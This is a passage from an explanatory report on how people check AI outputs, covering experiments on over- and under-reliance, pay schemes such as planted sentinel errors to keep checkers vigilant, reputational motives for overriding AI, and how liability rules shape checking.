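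Either mistake makes a person overrule the AI too often, which limits his value as a safeguard. In the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the work. GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3 percent of the time.

| Who decides | Share of statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| The AI where it is confident, people without its help elsewhere | 74.7% |
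| The AI where it is confident, people who see its assessment elsewhere | 74.9% |

People improved on the AI's judgment where it was unsure, and were right 62 percent of the time on statements it rated fifty-fifty. Where it was confident, they would have done better to follow it. More precise information from the AI helped overall, contrary to Dell'Acqua's conclusion, because people's effort fell too little to cancel the benefit. The results may differ because effort fell more in Dell'Acqua's experiment, by nearly 40 percent according to Agarwal and colleagues.

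Agarwal and colleagues then calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, if people responded to its assessments as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, Sol alone judged 86.4 percent of the statements correctly. If people saw its assessments and always made the final decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent. The best division of labour would still send 13.9 percent of the statements to people, but it would improve on Sol's own score by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with a gain of 2.3 points for GPT-4o. Even these figures may overstate what people add, because when the researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they attributed 12 to a wrong or ambiguous answer key. However, the participants were amateurs answering for small sums, and a specialist with knowledge the AI lacks could add much more.

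### Checking text and code

In these experiments, people answered yes-or-no questions on which they could easily form their own view, and they overruled the AI too often. In research on language models and coding agents, by contrast, people accepted AI output too readily. In the studies Mitchell and colleagues review, users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced software developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Even experts relied on AI too much, especially when working slightly outside their field, as when a developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

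The form of the output may explain much of the difference. A fact-checker who glances at a statement has a hunch about whether it is true and can weigh that hunch against the AI's answer. A developer who receives a thousand lines of code has nothing to compare it with, and writing his own version would mean doing the work himself, so he looks for a quick sign that the code is sound. In the main model's terms, this is a check with a low cost and a low detection rate. Running the tests takes seconds, but it exposes only the faults that someone thought to test for. The presence of a citation is an even weaker sign, because the cited source may not support the claim, as often happened in the HalluHard test.

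This evidence is weaker than the experiments on recruiters and fact-checkers. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and some of the evidence they cite is developers' own accounts of their work. Such accounts show which shortcuts people take, but not how many errors get through as a result. The safest conclusion is that over-reliance and under-reliance both occur, and that employers can't assume they know which one affects their staff. A warning to "trust the AI less" would help a developer who skims code but harm a radiologist who already gives the AI only a quarter of the weight they should.

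Mitchell and colleagues want developers of AI agents to build in pauses at important steps, and employers to rotate the people who supervise the agents. These measures make it easier to stay attentive, but they don't motivate supervisors who gain nothing from doing so. The obvious way to motivate them is with money.

### Why paying for accuracy becomes more expensive

Suppose an employer wants a worker to check every AI output but can see only whether the finished work is right, not whether the worker checked it. The employer therefore threatens to deduct a penalty B from the worker's pay for each error that gets through. For simplicity, assume every unsound output is an error, so the AI's error rate is 1 − p.

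If the worker does not check, an error gets through with probability 1 − p. If he checks, he finds a share m of the errors, and the probability falls to (1 − m)(1 − p). A check therefore reduces the chance of a penalty by m(1 − p), and it costs him k. He will check only if

B ≥ k / [m(1 − p)]

With a checking cost of 2 and a detection rate of 0.8, the penalty must be at least 25 when the AI errs on 10 percent of tasks, 250 at 1 percent and 2,500 at 0.1 percent. Each check takes the same work, but at 0.1 percent the worker does a thousand checks for every error the AI makes, and the penalty for that one error has to make them all worthwhile.

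According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of research by the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, even where a human and an AI together would produce the best results. The professors call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*.

A high penalty is a problem because few workers could pay it. A worker who always checks would rarely incur it, and in this example his penalties would average only 0.5 per task at each of the three error rates. If he could pay them when they came, the employer could raise his wage by 2.5 per task to cover both the penalties and the effort of checking, and both would be satisfied. But at the 0.1 percent error rate, a worker who earns 20 per task would lose the pay from 125 tasks if he missed a single error, and many would refuse the job. If the most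 a worker can lose is 100, no penalty will make him check once the AI errs on fewer than 2.5 percent of tasks.

The employer can instead pay a bonus whenever the finished work is right. The bonus has to be as large as the penalty was, because it must create the same gap between success and failure. But the worker collects it on almost every task, including the many on which the AI was right and his check found nothing. The employer can recover only part of this money by cutting the basic wage, since he can't cut it below zero. The table also assumes that each error that gets through costs the employer 10,000.

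| AI error rate | Bonus needed for correct work | Average bonus paid per task | What a check saves the employer per task | What a check costs the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 24.5 | 800 | 2 |
| 1% | 250 | 249.5 | 80 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 2,500 | 2,499.5 | 8 | 2 |

In all three rows, a check saves more than it costs. But at an error rate of 1 percent, the employer would have to pay about 250 to save 80, so he gives up on checks that would still be worth doing.

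The Wharton summary lists three ways a rational manager might respond. He may delay adopting the better AI, use it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. The example shows that the third response can make financial sense. With an AI that errs on 3.5 percent of tasks, bonuses and uncaught errors together cost the employer about 141 per task. With one that errs on only 2 percent, they cost about 165, because the bonus grows faster than the losses from errors shrink. A more accurate AI leaves him better off than the 3.5 percent one only when its error rate drops below about 1.4 percent, and by then he no longer pays anyone to check it.

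The threshold also makes such contracts fragile, because workers differ in how many errors they find. At an error rate of 10 percent, a worker who finds 80 percent of the errors needs a penalty of at least 25 to make checking worthwhile, and one who finds 70 percent needs nearly 29. With a penalty of 27, the first would check everything and the second nothing. Huang and colleagues show in their model that arbitrarily small differences in the ability to verify can produce such sharp differences in behaviour.

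Bastani and Cachon advise favouring AI whose weaknesses are predictable, according to the Wharton summary. In the example, suppose the AI errs on 1 percent of all tasks, but every error falls within a recognisable 5 percent of them. The error rate in that group is then 20 percent, so a bonus of 12.5 on those tasks is enough to make a worker check them, instead of 250 on every task, and the rest need no checking.

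### Planting errors to reward care

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show that the problem is not specific to simple bonuses. They consider a worker who chooses how much effort to make, where more effort finds more of the AI's errors but costs increasingly more. His pay can never be negative, which is the limit on workers' means in its simplest form. If his pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct outputs, and he cares only about average earnings, the average payment needed to sustain a given level of effort is at least

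C / (1 − p)

where C is a constant that depends on the effort required. (Yin and colleagues use p for the AI's error rate, so the formula here translates it into the notation for AI reliability.) A hundredfold improvement in the AI raises this minimum a hundredfold, as in the table above.

Yin and colleagues then allow almost any payment rule that depends on the accuracy of the finished work, including thresholds, prizes for overall accuracy, comparisons between workers, and random spot checks. Spot checks fail because the items the employer inspects are nearly always right, whether or not the worker looked at them. The paper proves that under all these rules the required payment still grows without limit as errors vanish. But for a worker who cares about average earnings, the minimum it establishes grows only with the logarithm of 1/(1 − p), which triples as the error rate falls from 10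 percent to 0.1 percent. Because this is only a minimum, the theorem leaves open how quickly the payment must rise.

Their solution is to stop relying on the AI's natural errors. The employer takes a small share of the tasks, written ρ, and deliberately shows the worker a wrong AI output. Yin and colleagues call these *sentinel tasks*. The employer knows the right answer in advance and pays a bonus b when the worker finds it. The worker does not know which tasks are planted, so he has to treat every task as if it might be one. In their theorem, he chooses his effort at the point where

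ρ × (value of the bonus to him) × (extra chance of finding an error) = (extra cost of effort)

with both "extra" terms referring to a little more effort. The AI's error rate does not appear. As long as the bonus is positive and the worker can't recognise the planted tasks, he makes at least some minimum effort on every task, however accurate the AI becomes.

In the running example, suppose the employer plants errors in 5 percent of tasks. A check then has a 4 percent chance of earning the bonus, so a bonus of 50 covers the check's cost of 2 on average. The employer pays an average of 2 per task in bonuses, whether the AI errs on one task in ten or one in ten thousand.

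A bonus for correcting the AI's real errors may work less well than one for catching planted errors. The theorem doesn't cover a bonus for real errors, because it depends on what the AI got wrong as well as on whether the finished work is right. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a bonus of 2,500 for each corrected error would also cost 2 per task on average. But a diligent worker would wait an average of 1,250 tasks for each payment, and might well conclude long before then that there was nothing to find. Planted errors allow smaller, more frequent bonuses. They may also help workers stay good at spotting errors, since human inspectors tend to miss targets they seldom see.

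Yin and colleagues tested the method on two existing datasets. One was a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 American election, which they used to estimate how many people approved of the candidates' messages after the vote. The other concerned a link between two properties of proteins. In both tests, an employer with a fixed budget pays people to label some of the cases and uses an AI's predictions for the rest. The method needed less money than the methods they compared it with to reach the same statistical precision, about 80 percent less on the survey and about 70 percent less on the proteins.

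Yin and colleagues calculated these savings without having anyone label cases for the experiments. They assumed that workers respond to pay exactly as the model predicts, with a detection rate equal to effort and a cost equal to half the square of effort. The savings also come from choosing which cases to label as well as how to pay for them. The experiments show that the method is efficient if people behave as the theory says, but they did not test whether people do.

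Planting errors also costs more than the bonus alone, because someone has to prepare each sentinel task and know its answer, and the worker's time on it produces no new work. In one of the paper's worked cases, the best share of planted tasks depends on the bonus and the fixed pay per task. If both are 1, the formula gives a share of 41 percent. If the bonus is ten times the fixed pay, the share falls to about 9 percent. An employer who can't offer large bonuses must therefore use much of the workers' time on planted tasks.

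The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or workers will learn to spot them and ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output or reusing its past mistakes that someone has corrected, which are better disguised. Realistic errors are easier to plant in picture labels than in a legal brief or a diagnosis. A hospital that showed its doctors false reports would also have to make sure it withdrew every one they missed before it affected a patient.

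A reward that does not depend on the AI's error rate also risks keeping people checking after it has stopped being worthwhile. If a missed error costs 10,000, a check that costs 2 is no longer worthwhile once the AI errs on fewer than one task in 4,000. The worker would not notice this because of the planted errors, so the employer would have to notice it and end the scheme.

### Paying people to decide for themselves

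An employer can also reward people for not relying on the AI. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, begin with the reason why even a well-informed person follows an AI too often. Working out the answer himself takes effort, and accepting the AI's answer takes none. He will therefore accept it even when he is the better judge, as long as his advantage in accuracy is smaller than

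cost of effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

If a person earns 6 pence for a right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one, and avoiding the effort of working out the answer is worth a penny to him, he will accept an AI's answer even if the AI is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than he is. For example, he would accept the answer of an AI that is right 60 percent of the time, although he would be right 75 percent of the time himself. A bonus for right answers that he works out alone can remove this bias towards the AI. The bonus must equal the value he puts on avoiding the effort divided by his own accuracy, which is 1.3 pence in this example.

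Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people in three equal groups. Participants had five minutes to identify up to 30 blurred pictures. For each picture, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept that answer or choose one themselves from sixteen categories. The first group earned 6 pence for every right answer. The second earned 3 pence for every right answer, plus 3 pence if they had chosen it themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence if they had chosen the answer themselves and the AI was unsure. The most anyone could earn was the same in all three groups.

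| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to answer, then repeated the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Answers that were right | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed, of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

With a bonus on every picture, people almost stopped accepting the AI's answer outright. But much of this change was only apparent, since they often clicked the button to answer for themselves and then entered what the AI had said. Some explained that they did this to collect the bonus. Some repeated answers must reflect honest agreement, but that can't account for the rise in repeated answers from 17 to 45 percent.

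The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly improved accuracy, by one percentage point overall and by about seven points on pictures that people identify better than the AI. The overall difference is 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, an effect of that size would normally give a test statistic of about 0.5 (the usual threshold for significance is about 2), but they report 5.04. Their weighting of the data seems to have greatly inflated the sample size used in the test. By the same calculation, the seven-point gain could also be due to chance, but the fall in reliance is far too large for that.

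The targeted bonus also did not increase the number of correct answers. People who received it found the task more demanding and completed fewer pictures. Multiplying the averages in the table gives about 15.4 correct answers per person in five minutes, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. An employer who needed each decision to be right might accept the slower work, but one with a long queue of routine cases probably would not.

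The bonus on every picture failed because it rewarded a choice that people could make without thinking. Planted errors prevent this particular shortcut, because a worker who repeats the AI's answer on a sentinel task gets it wrong and earns nothing. Yin and colleagues' simulations can't show whether real workers would find another way around them.

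## How does concern for reputation change the way people use and check AI?

The participants in the experiments on pay worked for strangers and for small sums. Doctors, lawyers and engineers also have a reputation to protect, which can matter more to them than a bonus. Concern for reputation includes at least three motives, which affect how people use AI in different ways. Professionals may fear losing clients if their decisions cause harm, which makes them more careful with AI. They may want their superiors to think they are competent, which can lead them to override good advice from AI. Or they may fear blame for ignoring advice that turns out to be right, which can lead them to follow bad advice.

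### Losing clients after causing harm

In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, the reputational loss d is the same whether the decision-maker checked the AI, followed it blindly or never consulted it. He can therefore reduce his expected reputational loss only by making harm less likely.

The table below shows this effect in the earlier worked example, where the decision-maker also pays the victim's compensation. Only d changes from row to row.

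| Reputational loss (d) | Uses and checks the AI from p = | Stops checking at p = |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.894 |
| 20 | 0.253 | 0.957 |
| 40 | 0.361 | 0.975 |

Both limits of the checking range rise with d. At a reliability of 0.93, a surgeon with a d of 4 operates without checking the AI's output, while a more worried surgeon, with a d of 20, still checks it. At a reliability of 0.2, the surgeon with a d of 4 uses the AI and checks it, while the one with a d of 20 ignores it and never operates. The checking range widens slightly as d goes from 0 to 4, then narrows because the upper limit has little room left to rise while the lower one keeps rising.

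Concern for reputation in this sense never leads him to override the AI for show, because disagreeing with it earns him nothing in itself.

De Chiara and colleagues count d as a real loss to society. That is reasonable for a doctor's distress at hurting a patient, but less so for lost business, because patients who leave one surgeon usually go to another. If d only moves income between surgeons, the row with d at 0 shows what would be best for society as a whole. By that standard, a surgeon with a d of 4 goes on checking for somewhat too long, and he refuses to use an AI with a reliability between 0.101 and 0.136 that would have been worth using with a check. The safe action never harms his reputation in this model, so he has no reputational reason to avoid being too cautious.

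### Overriding the AI to look able

A professional's reputation can also depend on how he reached a decision, even if the decision harms nobody. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows how this can lead a rational person to reject advice he knows is better than his own judgement. Economists call this motive *career concerns*, the wish to be thought able because future pay depends on it.

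His model has a worker and a manager. The worker must forecast which of two equally likely outcomes will occur, such as whether the firm's cash flow will rise or fall. The worker knows whether he is skilled, but the manager thinks he is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. Both see the AI's forecast, but only the worker sees his own evidence. A skilled worker's evidence is right more often than the AI, and an unskilled worker's is right less often. The worker announces his forecast, the outcome becomes known, and the manager revises his opinion of the worker. The worker cares only about that opinion.

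Without the AI, skilled and unskilled workers would both report their evidence honestly, because the manager could judge them only by their accuracy. With the AI, the firm would like unskilled workers to repeat the AI's forecast and skilled workers to trust their own evidence. Weitzner proves that this can't be an equilibrium. If only skilled workers contradicted the AI, any worker could pass as skilled by contradicting it, so unskilled workers would do it too. But if unskilled workers always followed their own evidence, contradicting the AI would no longer be a sign of skill, and they would do better to side with the AI because it is more often right. In equilibrium, they therefore override the AI some of the time, just often enough that following it and overriding it are equally good for their reputation.

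Suppose the skilled worker's evidence is right 90 percent of the time, the AI 75 percent and the unskilled worker's evidence 60 percent. When the unskilled worker's evidence contradicts the AI, the AI is right two times in three. Solving Weitzner's equations for these values shows that he nevertheless follows it on only 34 percent of those occasions. The manager, who began with a belief of 50 percent that the worker was skilled, ends up with one of these beliefs:

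| | Forecast proves right | Forecast proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worker agreed with the AI | 55% | 14% |
| Worker contradicted the AI | 69% | 27% |

Overriding the AI improves the worker's standing whether he is right or wrong. The unskilled worker still doesn't do it every time, because his overrides are usually wrong. He overrides the AI on about 30 percent of tasks, nearly the same share as the skilled worker, so a manager who only counted overrides couldn't tell which kind of worker he had. The manager would also have to check whether the overrides were right, as three quarters of the skilled worker's are but only a third of the unskilled worker's.

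The firm gets only part of the AI's potential benefit. In the next table, the workers stay the same and the AI changes. Without AI, the two kinds of worker would be right 75 percent of the time on average.

| AI alone is right | Unskilled worker follows the AI when his evidence differs | Workers with the AI are right | If unskilled workers always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 11% | 75.3% | 77.5% |
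| 75% | 34% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| 85% | 54% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

Workers override a better AI less often, because doing so is more likely to end in an embarrassing mistake. Even so, with the best AI in the table, the firm would be right more often if it ignored its workers. Weitzner gives an example in which the three accuracies are close, at 62, 60 and 55 percent. The unskilled worker then follows the AI on only 1.5 percent of disagreements. Workers with the AI are right 58.5 percent of the time, which is less often than the AI alone and hardly more often than workers without it.

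Weitzner considers several remedies and finds a drawback in each. If the manager could not see the AI's forecast, workers would gain nothing by contradicting it. But the people who maintain the AI need to see its output, and the firm would be tempted to look at it to find out which workers are skilled. Showing workers the AI's forecast only after they have committed themselves removes the distortion, but it also means they can't use the forecast. A guaranteed wage would remove the motive to contradict the AI, but it would attract unskilled workers, and skilled ones could leave for better offers. The problem matters most for important, infrequent decisions, because a manager who sees hundreds of decisions soon learns which workers are skilled.

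Weitzner cites as evidence a study of bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which 90 percent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. He acknowledges that some of those judges may simply have been mistaken. The kind of overconfidence that Agarwal and colleagues measured in their fact-checkers would produce the same figures.

The worker in this model gets his evidence without effort and can't check the AI, but the manager's beliefs suggest what would happen if the worker could check it. Being right raises his standing with the manager by more than 40 percentage points, while contradicting the AI raises it by about 13. An easy check that told him whether to trust the AI would therefore be well worth making. Career concerns can encourage real checking as long as the manager eventually learns who was right. If the outcome never becomes known, as with many legal settlements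 and cautious diagnoses, the manager can judge the worker only by whether he disagreed with the AI.

### Whether to show the AI's reasons

Weitzner's AI gives only a forecast. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines what changes when the user can also see why the AI disagrees with him. The paper distinguishes cases where the AI found something he missed, such as a clause in a contract, from cases where it weighed the same facts differently. A professional can accept the first kind of correction without much loss of pride, but accepting the second means conceding that the AI has better judgement.

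They find that hiding the AI's reasons can make people more willing to accept its advice and, when careers are at stake, can make their decisions more accurate. Suppose an AI reports cancer on a scan that a skilled radiologist considered clear. If she knew the AI had spotted an abnormality she missed, she would put the chance of cancer at 70 percent. If she knew it had only given more weight to a shadow she had already seen, she would put the chance at 40 percent and keep to her own reading. If she can't tell which it was, and both are equally likely, she puts the chance at 55 percent and accepts the AI's reading every time.

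Without the reasons, this radiologist would be right in 55 percent of such cases, down from 65 percent with them. But hiding them can improve the decisions of less skilled colleagues who imitate her to look skilled. When she openly rejects the AI's judgement, they reject it too, even when they would do better to accept it. Hiding the reasons leads her to accept it more often, so they can accept it too without revealing that they are less skilled. Whether decisions improve overall must depend on how many such colleagues there are and how much accuracy the skilled ones lose. Li and colleagues see a similar benefit in letting people use AI privately, so that an evaluator can't tell whether they deferred to it.

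They also argue that hiding the AI's reasons can lead people to investigate more. A doctor who can read the reasons may find them sensible and look no further, while one who sees only the conclusion may order another test. This helps when the extra evidence comes from the patient or the contract itself. It is poor advice for lawyers using generative AI, because their main danger is an invented source. A lawyer can look up a citation only if the AI shows it, so hiding the sources would make checking harder and let more errors through.

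### Following the AI to avoid blame

Both of these models treat agreement with the AI as a possible embarrassment, but in many workplaces it is safer to agree. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the judge will face harder questions if the algorithm had advised against release than if it had supported it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who suffers an extra loss when he goes against a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. Institutions may audit or criticise people who depart from recommendations, and people may also treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel a loss more keenly when they have departed from it.

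In their model, the person has information of his own and must choose between a safe and a risky action. Write G for the gain he forgoes if he plays safe when the circumstances were good, L for what he loses if he takes the risk when they were bad, and X for the extra loss from having ignored the recommendation. (McLaughlin and Spiess let the extra loss differ between the two mistakes.) He takes the risk if he thinks the probability of bad circumstances is no higher than

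- G / (G + L) when there is no recommendation
- (G + X) / (G + X + L) when the AI recommends the risky action
- G / (G + L + X) when the AI recommends the safe action

In the running example, G is 4 and L is 20, because a bad outcome brings the decision-maker a loss of 24 and a gain of 4. Without blame, he acts if he thinks the danger is one in six or less. If X is 6, he accepts a danger of up to 33 percent when the AI recommends taking the risk, but only up to 13 percent when it advises against it. These limits apply to his estimate of the danger after he has taken the AI's information into account, so blame changes his decision even when he learns nothing more from it about the patient or the case.

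Blame can also make checking pointless. In the running example, the probability of danger is 30 percent before anyone consults the AI. If a check showed that a favourable recommendation was baseless, the decision-maker's estimate would return to 30 percent, which is below his new limit of 33 percent. He would go ahead anyway, so he has no reason to check. This happens once X exceeds about 4.6, roughly what he gains from the risky action. The calculation assumes that others would blame him even for rejecting advice he had found worthless. If he can prove the fault and escape the blame, checking becomes useful to him again.

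Such blame is probably one-sided. People rarely learn that an operation that was never done would have succeeded, but everyone learns about one that went wrong after a warning. A doctor who puts the danger at 15 percent would therefore operate if he were deciding alone but refuse after the AI's warning, even though his estimate already takes that warning into account. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the AI issue fewer warnings if people are reluctant to overrule them, and that it make no recommendation in borderline cases, which leaves people free to use their own knowledge.

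There is less evidence that people use AI as cover for mistakes than that they want to look competent. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, cites a study by Albright suggesting that algorithmic recommendations may give judges cover when they make visible mistakes. His own experiments suggest the opposite.

### Experiments on being watched

Almog ran two experiments on whether people use AI less when someone can see how much they rely on it. In both, participants sorted 50 blurred pictures into sixteen categories. They gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could switch if the two differed, which let Almog tell exactly when they had changed their minds. Participants knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time.

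The larger experiment, reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), took place in July 2025 on Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers. Almog paid 450 American workers with experience in similar jobs $10 each and told them that 30 percent would return at double the pay. A human resources specialist would score the workers to help decide who returned. For one third of the workers, chosen at random, the specialist saw only the share of final answers that were right. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was instructed to judge who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

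The earlier experiment used 220 Americans from Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. They could win a $5 bonus if their final answer to one randomly chosen picture was right. Everyone had to join a one- to two-minute video call at the end to hear whether they had won. Half knew in advance that the researcher would also use the call to compare their reliance on the AI with the average.

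| | Upwork, reliance private | Upwork, reliance visible | Prolific, no review | Prolific, reliance reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Right in the end | 79.1% | 76.4% | 80.9% | 78.2% |

In both experiments, people switched answers less often when they expected someone to see how much they relied on the AI, and their accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower. On Upwork, the share of workers who beat the AI's score of 85 percent fell from 24.7 to 18.5 percent.

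Almog looked for signs that the Upwork workers whose reliance was visible had made up for using the AI less. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, a weakly significant difference, but those answers were no more accurate, and they were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog took the workers whose reliance was private and cancelled 14 percent of their switches to the AI's suggestions at random, their average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 points. The workers whose reliance was visible gained 20.3 points, so rejecting more suggestions reduced their accuracy about as much as rejecting them at random would have.

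Money and careers can't explain the result on Prolific, because the bonus depended only on accuracy and the participants had no reason to expect to meet the researcher again. Before the call, 42 of the 110 people whose reliance was under review said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 others. This suggests that embarrassment alone can have about as large an effect as the prospect of losing work, although the Prolific and Upwork participants differ too much for a close comparison. On Prolific, the effect appeared only among non-white participants, but this was an exploratory finding from a small sample, and Almog found no such difference on Upwork.

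The Upwork results fit Weitzner's prediction that people override an AI more when an evaluator can see them do it, but they fit his explanation less well. In his model, overriding the AI impresses evaluators because some workers are better than the AI, but on Upwork no worker was more accurate than the AI without its help. Almog also told half of the workers whose reliance on the AI was visible that the specialist already knew of their strong records. If they had been overriding the AI to prove their ability, this should have reassured them, but they switched to the AI's answer just as rarely as the other half. Some said the praise had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. The reassurance was only a sentence or two, and the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

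The workers were right to expect a penalty, at least from one another. Almog rehired some of them and asked 93 to score other workers' profiles, offering a payment that depended on how well a worker they favoured did next. The evaluators deducted slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer. This need not be prejudice, because if two workers have the same final score, the one who switched less often did better without help. An evaluator who thinks the score was partly luck may reasonably prefer that worker.

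Almog concludes that workers fear looking unsure of their own judgement. He let them choose a sentence for their public feedback. When the feedback would also report their use of AI, 26 percent chose a sentence about confidence in their judgement, compared with 12 percent when it would not. But he had reminded the workers whose AI use would be reported that heavy use might worry future employers, which may have prompted the choice. Effort was the most popular topic in both groups.

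### Telling the motives apart

The clearest way to distinguish between different concerns about reputation is to hide the AI's recommendation from observers while leaving everything else visible. People who fear losing clients after harm should behave as before, because only the outcome matters to them. People who want to look competent should override the AI less, because nobody can see them do it, while people who fear blame for ignoring the AI should override it more. Almog varied what observers could see in this way and found that the wish to look independent was stronger than any fear of blame.

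That result may not carry over to a hospital or a court. A wrongly sorted picture harmed nobody, so the participants had no reason to fear that a mistake would lose them clients. The specialist on Upwork saw how often each worker had switched, but never investigated any decision that had gone wrong. Fear of blame arises when someone does investigate a bad decision and the AI's warning is on file. The same doctor might therefore override the AI on routine scans that her department head reviews in bulk, but follow it on a dangerous case that could lead to an inquiry.

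| | Fear of losing clients after harm | Wish to look able | Fear of blame for ignoring the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others must see | The harm, and who caused it | The professional's answer and the AI's | The AI's recommendation and the bad outcome |
| Effect on overriding | Only when a check finds a fault | Too much | Too little |
| Typical mistake | Refusing to use a mediocre AI | Rejecting good advice | Following advice that he privately doubts |
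| If the AI's recommendation is hidden from others | No change | Fewer overrides | More overrides |

An employer can also separate the motives by recording people's opinions before they see the AI's, as Almog did. If people override the AI to look competent, many of their overrides will be wrong, and if they follow it to avoid blame, many of the opinions they gave up will have been right. An employer who records only whether people agreed with the AI can't see either pattern.

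Whether concern for reputation leads professionals to check AI outputs properly depends on what they gain by checking. A surgeon who fears losing patients gains nothing by pretending to check, because that doesn't make harm less likely. He will check properly, provided that patients can trace the harm to him. His motive weakens when harm takes years to appear or has many possible causes. A worker who wants to look competent has a reason to check properly if his manager finds out whether his overrides were right. If the manager only sees how often he disagrees with the AI, he can disagree at random and save himself the work. Similarly, participants whom Holstein and colleagues paid to answer for themselves often repeated what the AI had said.

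Someone who fears blame wants a record that will protect him, and a note that he reviewed the AI's advice and agreed with it may do that even if he didn't read the advice carefully. He has a reason to look for faults only if his employer will accept a documented fault as grounds for rejecting the advice. Otherwise, finding a fault leaves him worse off, because he must either act on advice he knows is baseless or reject it and risk the blame.

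## Can reputation take the place of legal liability?

A surgeon who fears losing patients has a reason to check an AI's advice even if the law never makes him pay for a mistake. If that fear is strong enough, the law could make the developer compensate victims without making professionals careless. The simplest way to find out how strong it must be is to hold the AI's reliability and price fixed and change only who pays. (Whether a liable developer would build a more reliable AI is a separate question.)

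### What the professional still has to lose

In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, a bad outcome costs the decision-maker γH + d, his share of the victim's compensation plus his reputational loss. This is H + d under operator liability and only d under developer liability. The earlier formulas for the checking range still apply with γH + d in place of H + d, so his average loss from acting blind becomes

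A = q(γH + d) − V

Developer liability protects the user only when he follows the AI's advice. If he takes the risky action without consulting the AI, or against its advice, he compensates the victim himself.

The next table keeps the values from the earlier worked example (V = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2) and changes only the reputational loss and the liability rule.

| Reputational loss (d) | Under operator liability, he checks when p is between | Under developer liability, he checks when p is between |
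|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.136 and 0.894 | Never: he acts on every favourable recommendation |
| 14 | 0.213 and 0.944 | Never: he acts on favourable recommendations once p exceeds 0.034 |
| 20 | 0.253 and 0.957 | 0.101 and 0.833 |
| 40 | 0.361 and 0.975 | 0.253 and 0.957 |

With d at 4, reputation can't replace liability at all. If he acts without checking, he gains 4 from the risky action and loses 1.2 in reputation on average, so he comes out 2.8 ahead even when the recommendation is baseless. A check is therefore worthless to him. If he could hide its result, he would go ahead even after finding a fault. If a court could discover the result, finding a fault would end his protection and force him to give up a profitable action, so he would rather not know. At a reliability of 0.5, his favourable recommendations lead to harm in 7.5 percent of consultations, compared with 1.5 percent when he is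 liable and checks.

The professional would even consult an AI that based its recommendations on coin tosses. Half of them would be favourable, and following those would earn him an average of 1.4 per consultation. The developer would pay an average of 3 in compensation, so together they would lose 1.6. An AI can therefore be valuable to a professional because it shifts liability to the developer, even if its recommendations contain no information.

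When d is 20, reputation makes the operator check under developer liability, but he checks too much when the AI's reliability is low and too little when it is high. The standard here is how much he would check under operator liability, because De Chiara and colleagues count d as a loss to society. At a reliability of 0.2, he should ignore the AI and take the safe action. Instead he uses it and checks its output, which earns him 0.29 per consultation, while the developer pays 0.48 in compensation. At 0.9, he should check but doesn't. This saves him 0.14 in effort, but the errors he would have caught cause a total loss of 0.32 across all parties.

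The excess checking at the low end comes from risk-taking rather than caution. He is now willing to take a risk he would have avoided if he had to pay for the harm.

Rearranging the condition for checking shows how much he must have at stake before he checks at any level of reliability. His total loss from a bad outcome, γH + d, must be at least

(V/q) × mV/(mV − k)

which is about 14.2 in the example. A reputational loss of that size would be enough by itself. Someone with a d of 4 would have to bear at least 51 percent of the victim's compensation as well.

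Abolishing liability altogether can lead to much more harm than making the developer liable. De Chiara and colleagues write that the decision-maker would behave the same way under both rules, but this does not hold in their own example when d is 4. Without any liability, he would no longer need a favourable recommendation from the AI to avoid paying, so he would take the risky action every time, even against the AI's advice, and do harm in 30 percent of cases. Under developer liability, with an AI reliability of 0.9, he would do harm in 1.5 percent of cases. When d is 20, he behaves the same way under both rules because his reputation stops him from acting without a favourable recommendation.

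### Can developer liability make professionals too cautious?

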